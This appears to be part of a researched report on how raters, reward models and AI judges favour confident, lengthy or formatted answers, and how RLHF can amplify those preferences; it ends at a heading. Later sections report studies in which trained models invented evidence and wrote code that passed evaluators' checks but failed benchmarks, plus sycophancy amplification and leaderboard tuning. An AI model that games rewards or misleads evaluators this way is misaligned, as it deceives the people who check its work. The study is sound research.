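A difference in correctness predicts the vote better than a difference in confidence does. But the annotator finds differences in confidence more often, so overall the two traits predict votes almost equally strongly. Raters usually voted against the answer that admitted more uncertainty, and they very rarely chose a refusal. Both results fit the experiments in which people trusted hedged answers less and were least satisfied with refusals.

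Humor has a low strength because the answers differed in humor in only about 500 of the 10,000 pairs. In those pairs, the funnier answer won about as often as the more correct answer did in pairs that differed in correctness. So humor mattered to these raters when the answers differed in it, though some of the users may have asked for something funny.

The list has no trait for charisma. Enthusiasm, friendliness and creativity each cover part of it, and of these only creativity is more than slightly associated with winning.

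### Other raters and other questions

Findeis and colleagues ran the same analysis on two more collections. MultiPref contains about 10,000 comparisons, each judged by two experts, two non-experts and an AI model. PRISM contains about 8,000 conversations about values and controversial subjects.

| Strength of trait | Arena | MultiPref (all human raters) | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
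| Structured formatting | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Factual correctness | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Confident statements | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Admitting limitations or uncertainty | −0.05 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Humor | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Politeness | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Formal language | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

Arena's raters hardly cared about politeness or formal language, while PRISM's favored both. The preference for confidence varied the least of all 40 traits, with κ between 0.22 and 0.29 in all three collections when the annotator saw a difference in confidence. This preference therefore doesn't seem peculiar to Arena's users or the kinds of questions they ask.

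The penalty for admitting uncertainty was less consistent. It was clear only on Arena, and MultiPref's raters very slightly favored the answer that admitted more uncertainty. Raters can evidently like confident statements without disliking every admission of doubt, as the research on human advisers also found.

The effect of humor varied even more. In MultiPref and on Arena, the funnier answer usually won, but in PRISM it lost slightly more often than it won. Jokes may be less welcome in a conversation about a controversial subject. But the answers differed in humor in only 1% of PRISM's pairs, so this reversal is based on very few votes.

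In MultiPref, experts and non-experts preferred the same traits, but the experts' votes were less closely related to the traits measured. The strength of verbosity was 0.30 and 0.32 in the two sets of expert votes and 0.37 in both sets of non-expert votes. For structured formatting, it was 0.22 and 0.23 for experts and 0.25 and 0.26 for non-experts. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts may use simpler rules of thumb. Experts may also notice more of what is right or wrong in an answer, so its length may influence their votes less.

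It is less clear whether experts resist a confident tone. Confidence is not among the five traits that the researchers list as differing most between groups of raters, so its strength differed by no more than about 0.06 between any two groups. But its strength over all human raters was only 0.06, so even a small gap could matter.

All such results depend on who votes and what they ask. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a French government website that works like Arena and has collected more than 250,000 votes. The researchers warn that the choice of prompts, the user population and who chooses to take part all influence the votes. For example, the site is popular in schools and universities, and almost a third of its prompts are about science, technology and education.

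### How reliable are the trait labels?

In the Arena data, the annotator tended to pick the same answer as both more confident and more factually correct. Raters who cared only about correctness would therefore appear to reward confidence too, and vice versa. Each trait's strength is calculated without holding the other traits fixed, so the votes alone don't show which trait raters cared about.

People also disagree about which of two answers sounds more confident. Two members of the research team labeled 101 Arena pairs by hand. When both thought the answers differed in confidence, they picked the same one as more confident 67% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They agreed 90% of the time about which answer was more factually correct.

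The AI annotator matched the labelers' combined judgment 84% of the time on confidence but only 64% of the time on correctness. If it identifies the more correct answer 64% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to how people vote, then even raters who always voted for the more correct answer would agree with it only 64% of the time. Arena's raters agreed with it about 68% of the time.

The hand-labeled sample may understate the annotator's accuracy, since the two answers probably differed in correctness in only about 30 of those pairs, and the labelers may have made mistakes. But the annotator and the raters may also tend to make the same mistakes, such as crediting a detailed, confident answer that is wrong. In that case, part of the apparent reward for correctness is a reward for manner.

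The results can also change a lot with a different annotator. Findeis and colleagues compared newer models' answers with GPT-4o's. GPT-5.1 Chat scored as less confident than GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels (−0.12), but much more confident with Claude Haiku 4.5's (0.44). For humor, GPT-5.3 Chat scored 0.03 with Gemini's labels and 0.46 with Claude's. The 5% figure for humor on Arena comes from Gemini's labels, so the true share may be higher.

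The choice of annotator also affects the results for votes. When GPT-4o mini labeled 1,000 MultiPref comparisons, confidence had a strength of 0.21 in the expert votes, more than three times the figure from Gemini's labels for all of MultiPref's human raters. Part of the gap could come from the smaller sample or from using only experts. The direction of the result is more certain than its size, since confident answers tended to win in all three collections and with both annotators.

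### Where humor counts

Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, studied how preferences vary by topic. They took 18,319 Arena votes on English conversations with a single question and a clear winner. For each vote, GPT-4o listed preferences that could explain why the rater chose the winning answer. GPT-4o grouped the resulting 4,469 different preferences into broader categories, and the researchers kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of the votes.

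Clarity was a possible reason for 48% of the votes, thoroughness for 39%, accuracy for 29%, conciseness for 15% and engagement for 11%. A vote could have several reasons, so these figures add up to more than 100%.

In the arts and humanities, which made up 17% of the conversations, humor and innovation were the most distinctive preferences. In computer science and AI, preferences for humor and engagement were "almost nonexistent". Raters therefore seem to reward humor mostly where the user may want it.

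To check GPT-4o's explanations, the researchers showed 50 people pairs of answers, told them which answer in each pair had won, and asked them to choose likely reasons from a list. The participants selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other reason(s)" about 8% of the time. But like GPT-4o, they were guessing why someone else had voted, so the check shows only that the reasons are plausible. If a rater chose an answer because it sounded confident, both GPT-4o and the participants could easily attribute the choice to clarity or accuracy.

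### Style control

Arena's operators use a different method, which estimates the effects of several features together. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the organization that then ran the site, describes how style control adds terms for length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + ...)

Here β_A and β_B are the two models' scores, each z is a difference in style between the two answers, and each γ is the weight that best fits the votes. For length, the difference is

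(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

which the researchers then normalize so that they can compare the weights of different features. Dividing by the total makes the measure proportional. An answer of 520 tokens counts as barely longer than one of 500 (0.02), but an answer of 40 tokens counts as much longer than one of 20 (0.33). Once the formula gives length its own weight, a model no longer gets a higher score just for writing longer answers than its rivals.

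In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis and the tone of the answer, which Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted into five classes. These are the weights from both studies:

| Feature | Formatting only | Length and formatting | Length, formatting, emojis and tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | — | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.029 |
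| Bold text | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Emojis | — | — | −0.004 |
| Very positive tone | — | — | 0.029 |
| Positive tone | — | — | 0.015 |
| Neutral tone | — | — | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | — | — | −0.043 |
| Very negative tone | — | — | −0.003 |

Length has by far the largest weight. Between two equally strong models, a one-unit lead in normalized length raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. When length is added to the formula, the weight for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031, presumably because longer answers contain more lists.

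Even these modest weights changed the 2024 ranking considerably. When LMSYS controlled for both length and formatting, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 2nd to a tie for 1st, while GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th.

The adjusted scores still don't measure correctness. LMSYS acknowledges that length may go with quality, for instance when a longer answer works through its reasoning, and in those cases the adjustment removes credit the model deserved. The style control formula also has no term for assertiveness or humor, so a model that wins votes by sounding sure keeps that advantage in its score.

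Most of what users gain from better models probably comes from the models' intelligence rather than their style. Using LMArena's votes, the economist Caoui estimates that improvements in intelligence account for 61% of the average user's gain, and 71% for coding. A model's manner can still decide many individual votes, especially when two models are about equally capable.

### Positive and negative tone

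Tone made less difference than length in the regression, but its effect looks larger in the unadjusted win rates. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. These rates don't adjust for length or for which models wrote the answers, and enthusiastic models may also have been better in other ways. When LMArena removed length and formatting from the regression, the weight for a very positive tone rose from 0.029 to 0.042, so part of the advantage of enthusiastic answers is associated with their length and formatting.

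Very negative answers also did surprisingly well, beating neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Arena suggests that some users had asked for this tone, with prompts such as "Roast me", and rewarded models that played along. This is the closest the analysis comes to humor, and here too the users had probably asked for it.

Arena also takes the poor results of neutral answers as a sign that people prefer emotional expression to dry facts. But tone may be correlated with correctness. In the study's example of a negative tone, the answer scolds the user for an unnecessary detail in a riddle and then gets the riddle wrong, saying that a girl has seven sisters when she has one. A rater who voted against that answer might have disliked its tone, noticed the mistake, or both. The example of a very negative tone, however, correctly dismisses a nonsensical question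 about Egypt crossing the Golden Gate Bridge.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

An incident in April 2025 shows how far a model's manner on the leaderboard can differ from that of the model people can actually use. Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick on April 5. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) collected statements from Meta and LMArena about the incident. Meta's launch announcement, which he quotes, advertised a second-place leaderboard score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" that Meta had not released to the public.

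On April 8, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons in response to questions from users. It also changed its policies and said Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the site had not specifically forbidden customized models and that the version's name included the word "Experimental". Meta told reporters that it was testing various versions, including this one, which it had optimized for chat.

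Findeis and colleagues compared the two versions by giving the public version the prompts from the published comparisons and having their annotator compare its answers with the Arena version's. On their scale, 1 means that the Arena version showed more of a trait in every pair. The Arena version scored 0.97 for verbosity, 0.96 for bold and italic text, 0.95 for enthusiasm, and 0.92 for both friendliness and complimenting the user's question. It was less formal (−0.37) but admitted uncertainty almost as often as the public version (−0.03).

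LMArena then tested the public version, which did much worse. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the public version ranked 32nd, below several models that had been available for months, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Length and formatting explain only part of the gap. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, style control lowered the Arena version from second place to fifth, still far above 32nd. LMArena also lists it among the models that dropped when tone and emojis were added to the regression. The remaining difference could come from better content or from aspects of manner that the regression leaves out, such as compliments and a chatty style. Nobody voted on the pairs that Findeis and colleagues compared, so those pairs can't show which traits earned the high rank.

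## Do reward models and AI judges learn the same preferences?

Reward models and AI judges (language models that compare or grade answers) also respond to manner, some far more than others. When researchers made the worse of two answers sound more certain and the better one less certain, one judge reversed two thirds of its correct verdicts, while the most resistant judges reversed about 6%. Some reward models also favor jargon and vagueness much more than people do. AI judges usually agree with people about which answer is funnier, but they may give humor less weight.

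### Changing only the tone

A counterfactual test can show whether a confident tone caused an answer to win, which votes on unaltered answers can't. Researchers record a judge's verdict on a pair of answers, rewrite the answers in a different tone with the same content, and check whether the verdict changes. This is much easier with a model than with people, who may remember the first version.

In early tests, both reward models and AI judges preferred certainty. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2024) reported that reward models favored answers that came with a high confidence score, whatever their quality. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee et al., 2024) found that AI judges, including GPT-4o, marked answers down for expressing uncertainty.

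Zhou and colleagues later tested 18 judges with the JudgeBiasBench benchmark. For assertiveness, they started with 500 pairs of answers in which people had picked the better one, leaving out pairs where the worse answer was more than twice as long. Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote the worse answer to sound more confident and weakened or removed the confident wording in the better one. The researchers kept the 351 pairs in which a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with the original human choice after seeing the rewritten answers.

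Their measure is

bias sensitivity rate = correct verdicts that become wrong after rewriting / correct verdicts before rewriting

Prometheus-7B, a small model trained to grade answers, chose the better answer in about 225 of the 351 original pairs. After the rewriting, it got about 154 of those 225 wrong (68.4%). This rate excludes pairs that a judge got wrong from the start, since those mistakes may come from a lack of knowledge.

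| Judge | Kind | Correct before rewriting | Correct verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-7B | Trained to grade | 64.1% | 68.4% |
| Selene-1-Mini | Trained to grade | 80.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | General chatbot | 67.5% | 35.3% |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | Reward model | 81.8% | 21.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Reward model | 84.1% | 20.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General, reasoning | 88.3% | 11.6% |
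| o4-mini | General, reasoning | 88.6% | 10.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3 8B) | Reward model | 85.2% | 7.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | Reward model | 86.0% | 6.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General, reasoning | 87.2% | 5.9% |

Accuracy on ordinary pairs is a poor predictor of how often a confident tone will change a judge's verdicts. The Llama-based reward model in the fifth row was almost as accurate as the newer Skywork models before the rewriting, but its verdicts flipped about three times as often. Selene-1-Mini got 80% of the original pairs right, then reversed almost half of those verdicts after the rewriting. Zhou and colleagues suspect that training a model to grade answers can teach it to rely on superficial features. But the specialized graders tested were also fairly small, so size may explain part of the difference.

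### How much of this is bias?

Some verdicts would flip even if a judge had no preference for assertiveness, because rewriting changes many words and a judge that finds two answers about equally good may pick either one. Such random flips should also turn wrong verdicts into right ones. Across all twelve biases in the benchmark, GPT-3.5-Turbo changed 1,087 verdicts from right to wrong and only 118 from wrong to right, so chance can't explain its flips. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the numbers were 384 and 291. For the newer Llama-based Skywork model, which was tested on only nine of the biases, they were 288 and 243, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. Zhou and colleagues don't give these counts for assertiveness alone, but much of a 6% rate could be noise.

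The rewriting may also have changed which answer was really better. Two PhD students checked 16 of the assertiveness pairs and thought it had in one. If that share held for all 351 pairs, even a perfect judge would change about 6% of its verdicts, roughly as many as Claude did. One case in 16 is a very rough estimate, but it shows that the test can't reliably distinguish a slight bias from none.

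However, the filter may have hidden some bias. It removed every pair in which Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the worse answer after the rewriting, including pairs in which the confident tone caused that error. The same tone probably misleads other strong models too, so the remaining pairs may make strong judges look more resistant to it than they are.

The rewriting changed both answers, so the test also can't show whether AI judges like assertive answers or dislike hesitant ones. They may mainly penalize caution, as Hosking and colleagues' human raters seemed to.

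### Why did newer reward models improve?

The older Skywork reward model reversed 21.6% of its correct verdicts, and its two successors reversed 6% to 7%. The older model and one successor use the same size of Llama 3.1 model, so a larger model can't explain the drop. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to larger and better-filtered preference data. A reward model can therefore be trained without a strong bias toward assertiveness, even though human voters tend to choose confident answers.

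Better data may have helped because they contained fewer votes for confident wrong answers, or because they taught the model to recognize mistakes more reliably, which would reduce the influence of tone. The test can't distinguish these explanations, but the difference matters for questions that the reward model can't answer. If the model only became better at finding mistakes, it might still reward a confident tone whenever it couldn't find any.

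Counting flips also misses smaller effects. Across the nine biases that apply to reward models, rewriting reduced the older Skywork model's average score gap between the better and the worse answer by 30%, from 8.23 to 5.76. The newer Llama-based model's gap fell 7%, from 9.15 to 8.54. Since training uses the scores themselves, a wrong answer can gain reward from its manner even if it still scores below the right one.

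Formatting remains a bigger problem than assertiveness. When the worse answer got attractive formatting and the better one lost it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the two newer Skywork models reversed 20% to 22% of their correct verdicts.

### Do reward models depart from human choices?

JudgeBiasBench uses human choices between the original answers, but no human raters chose between the rewritten ones. If people would also have switched their choice after the rewrite, a reward model that switches is imitating them correctly. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) collected human verdicts on answers rewritten to vary length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, but not assertiveness.

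For each feature, the researchers used 100 questions. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers then tested four reward models trained on an earlier version of Skywork's data, along with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as AI judges.

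On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. Disagreement was lowest on list formatting, at about 15%, because people liked lists too. It was above 50% on both vagueness and jargon. The reward models favored answers with jargon even though jargon makes an answer harder for most people to read.

Models and people can favor a feature equally often and still disagree on individual pairs. On average, they differed by 20.5 percentage points in how often they chose the answer with more of the feature. That difference requires disagreement on at least 20.5% of pairs, so it accounts for about half of the 39.4% disagreement rate. The rest consists of disagreements in both directions that cancel out. For example, the reward models chose the flattering answer slightly less often than people did, but still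 disagreed with them on about 41% of the flattery pairs. Some of this disagreement must be noise in the human verdicts, since another three people would not always have reached the same majority.

The AI judges favored flattery much more than the reward models did. The judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

### How far do the training data explain this?

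Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the same features in 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers had a list, it was the recorded choice 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was the recorded choice 54.4% of the time. A model trained on these examples could learn to score answers higher for having either feature.

A reward model picks whichever answer scores higher, so even a small bonus can decide almost every comparison between otherwise equal answers. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 65.5% win rate corresponds to a bonus of 0.64 points, and a 54.4% win rate to only 0.18. If two answers differ only in jargon, a model that gives jargon the 0.18-point bonus will pick the one with more jargon every time, while predicting that people would pick it only 54.4% of the time. So the reward model may have learned the strength of people's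 preference correctly and still appear much more biased than they are. This may partly explain why the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices but −0.12 with people's choices on the rewritten pairs.

The training data explain the preference for vagueness less well. Vagueness had about the same relationship to human choices in the training examples as in the experiment, yet the models chose vague answers much more often than people did. Vague answers in the training data may also have had something else that people liked. In this study, a vague answer makes many general claims instead of a few specific ones, so a model could have learned to reward covering many points.

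### Tests of newer judges

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 AI judges, including the 2026 models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public collections. On recent Arena votes, the judges agreed with the human voter only 60% of the time on average, and the best judge reached 65%. On RewardBench, a benchmark with its own labels for the better answer, they agreed with the labels 87% of the time on average. Voters also disagree with each other, so no judge could match every vote, but AI judges can't substitute for individual human voters.

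One of the collections consists of answer pairs from a benchmark called RM-Bench. In each pair, the benchmark labels a plain answer as better than a more elaborate, formatted one.

| Judge | Correct on RewardBench | Correct when the worse answer was more elaborate |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 93% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92% | 63% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90% | 50% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 87% | 30% |

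Kimi K3 usually rejected the elaborate answers, but Mistral Small chose them 70% of the time. The two columns use different questions, so presentation may not account for the whole drop. But a judge that couldn't tell which answer was better would get about half the pairs right, so a score of 30% indicates a real preference for the elaborate answers. Size alone doesn't prevent the problem, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro also has it and is one of the largest models in the study.

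These newer results concern length and formatting. The assertiveness results in JudgeBiasBench come from judges released in 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how the leading models of late 2026 respond to a confident tone.

### Noticing a joke and valuing it

Two judges can disagree because they see different qualities in an answer or because they care about different qualities. To separate these, Cao and colleagues had each judge compare the answers on 87 attributes, one at a time and in both orders. They then fitted a formula that predicts the judge's overall choice:

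P(judge chooses A) = logistic(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d is 1 if the judge said that A had more of the attribute in both orders, −1 if it said the same of B, and 0 otherwise. Each w is the weight of that attribute in the judge's choices, and b is a constant. These are averages for some of the attributes:

| Attribute | Pairs with a clear difference | Agreement between judges who chose different winners | Labeled winner had more of it | Size of weight |
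|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer correctness | 35% | 66% | 79% | 3.94 |
| Factual accuracy | 40% | 64% | 74% | 1.15 |
| Fluency | 38% | 71% | 73% | 0.78 |
| Confidence | 47% | 84% | 65% | 0.83 |
| Assertiveness | 49% | 85% | 65% | 0.64 |
| Hedging | 35% | 89% | 54% | 0.57 |
| Humor | 11% | 92% | 55% | 0.82 |

(The average weight is 1. The labeled winner is the answer that each collection marks as better, according to people, an AI model or the benchmark's own criteria.)

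Even judges that chose different winners nearly always agreed on which answer was funnier, but they often disagreed about which was more accurate. These results include only comparisons in which each judge made the same choice in both presentation orders. Without that restriction, judges agreed no more often about attributes in general than about the winner.

Humor and confidence each had about a fifth of the weight of a correct final answer. The averages ignore the direction of each weight, so they don't show whether judges rewarded or penalized jokes. They may also understate the effect of sounding sure, because that effect can be split among closely related attributes such as confidence, assertiveness and forcefulness.

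In Cao and colleagues' data, the funnier answer was labeled the winner in only 55% of the pairs that differed clearly in humor. In Findeis and colleagues' analysis of Arena, the funnier answer won 69% of the time. The figures aren't directly comparable, because only some of Cao and colleagues' labels come from human votes and the two studies used different models to identify humor.

Cao and colleagues also asked seven people to judge 23 pairs, which the researchers had chosen mostly because the AI judges disagreed about them. People answered two or three questions about attributes for each pair. The majority of people and the majority of judges gave the same answer to 54 of the 55 questions, and the people were tied on the other. But the two groups chose the same overall winner in only 13 of the 22 pairs for which the people had a majority.

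In one pair, a user asked whether 1 + 1 is 11. One answer treated the question as a joke but mentioned that the sum is 2, and the other firmly corrected the user. All seven people and 19 of the 21 judges found the first answer funnier, while the other two judges saw no clear difference. The people preferred the joking answer by four to one, with two undecided, but the judges preferred the correction by 11 to 10.

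In another example, a user greeted the chatbot as Obi-Wan Kenobi, the Star Wars character. One answer played the part and the other explained that it was an AI. Every person and AI judge who gave a clear verdict rated the role-play more creative. Six people also chose it as the better answer and one was undecided, but the AI judges preferred the other answer by 12 to 9.

In both cases, people favored the playful answer more than the AI judges did. But two selected examples are weak evidence of a general difference, and the Arena user who originally voted on the arithmetic question chose the correction. If the difference does hold generally, developers who replaced human raters with AI judges would reward playfulness less.

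## How can training amplify a small bias in the ratings?

Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit in the model. By one calculation, if raters choose the more assertive of two equally correct answers only 55% of the time, training could raise the share of assertive answers from 20% to over 90%. Experiments suggest that training on imperfect feedback can make wrong answers more convincing, but the best-known experiment has serious flaws, and none measured how assertive the trained models sounded.

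### From a slight preference to a strong habit

Training rewards the policy for high-scoring answers, but the usual recipe also includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The policy therefore maximizes

average reward − β × divergence from the starting model

The divergence compares how likely the two models are to give each answer, and β sets how much it costs. A large β keeps the policy close to where it started, while a small β lets it pursue reward more freely. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what this does to any feature of the answers. (They define β the other way up, so that a larger value means a weaker penalty.)

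Take a model that answers either assertively or cautiously, and suppose assertive answers score Δ points more than equally correct cautious ones. The starting model is assertive in a share p of its answers, and training chooses a new share q. A small increase in q earns reward at the rate Δ and adds to the penalty at the rate

β × [ln(q / (1 − q)) − ln(p / (1 − p))]

It pays to keep increasing q until the two rates are equal, which happens when

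q / (1 − q) = p / (1 − p) × e^(Δ/β)

So training multiplies the odds of an assertive answer by e^(Δ/β). Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 55% preference corresponds to a gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20 points. For a model that starts out assertive 20% of the time, the results are:

| Penalty β | Odds multiplied by | Assertive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 27% |
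| 0.2 | 2.7 | 41% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 93% |

When β is 1, training multiplies the odds of an assertive answer by 55/45, the odds that raters prefer it. When β is 0.1, training multiplies them by that factor ten times. Even a 51% preference would raise the share of assertive answers from 20% to 36% at a β of 0.05.

The effect compounds if developers use the trained model as the new starting point and train again with the same reward gap. The odds multiply again, so two rounds at a β of 0.1 have the same effect as one round at 0.05.

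A reward model can also amplify a preference without any change to the policy. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. If the answers differ only in tone and assertive ones score even slightly higher, the system picks an assertive answer whenever there is at least one. With 12 answers from a model that is assertive 20% of the time, it would pick an assertive answer 93% of the time (1 − 0.8^12).

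### What the calculation assumes

The example assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' preference exactly, that assertiveness always earns the same bonus, and that training finds the best possible policy. Real training only approximates these conditions. The value of β means little by itself, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. The result also depends on the starting model already using both styles. If it were assertive in only one of every 1,000 answers, training with β = 0.1 would raise the share to just 0.7%.

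If the bonus varies from answer to answer, the highest scores matter most. Suppose nine in ten assertive answers score 0.2 points below the cautious ones, and the rest score 0.5 points above them. Assertive answers then score lower on average, so a developer who compared only the averages would expect training to make them less common. At a β of 1, their share does fall slightly, from 20% to 18%. But at a β of 0.1 it rises to 79%, because the policy concentrates on the few assertive answers that score very well.

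Raters can also offset a slight bias by consistently rejecting some assertive answers. Suppose they choose the assertive answer 55% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but in the tenth pair that answer contains an obvious mistake and they reject it 99% of the time. The average gap in log-odds is then −0.28, so light training would make the model less assertive. A small preference for a confident tone is therefore most dangerous where raters rarely catch errors.

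Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They added remarks such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure" to factual questions and generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

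The researchers then used best-of-N selection on new answers from a standard model. As the theory predicts, when N grew, the selected answer agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward model had scored agreement higher, and less often on the rest. The same should apply to assertiveness, but the researchers did not test this.

### Why manner is easier to learn than facts

The formula also applies to correctness, where it gives an implausible result. If raters choose the correct answer 70% of the time, the gap is 0.85 points, and at a β of 0.1 a model would go from being right half the time to being right more than 99.9% of the time. Nothing like this happens in practice, because the formula lets the policy choose separately for each question. A real model has to learn something that also works on questions it hasn't seen.

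A model can earn more reward on almost every question by leaving out hedges, but learning one person's date of birth doesn't help it with anyone else's. Some habits that make answers more accurate also carry over to other questions, such as checking calculations and reading passages more carefully. But if the model doesn't know a fact and can't find it out, it can't earn more reward by being right, except by luck.

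For training to favor correct answers, the reward model must also be able to recognize them. If it can't, correct and incorrect answers to a question get the same score on average, and only manner can make one score higher than another. The raters whose votes trained it may not have recognized the correct answers either. So training should affect manner most on questions that neither the policy nor the reward model can answer.

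### Training that made errors harder to catch

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes a model more convincing without making it more correct. They used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

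The models being trained were small: Llama 2 7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for programming. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, since people in a pilot study had usually checked programs with a few simple tests.

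People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. The 35 readers had three minutes per question, and the 10 programming students had ten minutes per program and could run the code. Both groups earned more when they judged correctly.

| | Reading, Arena reward model | Reading, task-specific reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in approval (points) | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
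| Evaluators' error rate, before → after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved, before → after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

(The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance after training. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540), so the evaluators weren't simply trying less hard. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, so a few gullible people can't explain the result.

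The researchers found that both the earlier and trained models invented evidence in the reading task, but the trained model's inventions were more convincing and its arguments contradicted themselves less. One reader approved a wrong answer because of made-up statistics. Trained models also wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the tests people tended to write. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3%, but the evaluator found its mistake because the code was more clearly structured.

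This is evidence about plausibility in general, and assertiveness may have played only a small part. The programming result also shows that being able to run the code, which should protect a rater from a confident tone, helps less when training has rewarded programs for passing simple checks.

### How well does the experiment hold up?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that flaws in the setup probably caused much of the effect. They found in the code that the policy received only about the first 480 tokens of each passage during training, although the passages averaged about 5,000. GPT-4o classified 86% to 89% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to settle the question. The reward models received no passage text.

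Under these conditions the policy usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognized it, so an argument that sounded good was almost the only way to earn more reward. Chandna and colleagues first repeated the training with the Arena reward model and the original settings, and reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. Each of their trained models also gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time, so its answers evidently no longer depended much on the questions.

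They then gave both models the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as reward rose. Most of the gain therefore came from access to the full passages, while the newer model or the new prompts removed the decline.

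Wen and colleagues reply that many companies also shorten texts during training, and that they withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to read long documents. The second point reasonably describes some raters. But the paper presented the setup as standard and did not mention that the policy saw so little of the text.

Chandna and colleagues show that the lack of improvement on the reading task was largely due to the experiment's design. They did not repeat the human study, so their critique doesn't establish that the corrected training would leave people's judgment unharmed. A model that is right 72% of the time could still have become more convincing when it is wrong, though it would do less damage overall because it would be wrong less often.

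The programming result is stronger. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. A more important limitation is that the reward was based on passing only two simple tests. This reward correlated with the students' verdicts almost as closely as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 against 0.63), but developers of coding models can usually run more tests.

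The original reading result still shows what can happen when neither the policy nor the reward model has the information needed to find the right answer. The policy learned to argue better instead of answering better. In the re-run, the policy could read the passage and learned to answer correctly, which supports the same explanation. How often ordinary training resembles the original experiment depends on how many questions neither model can answer.

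### Does rewarding agreement ruin calibration?

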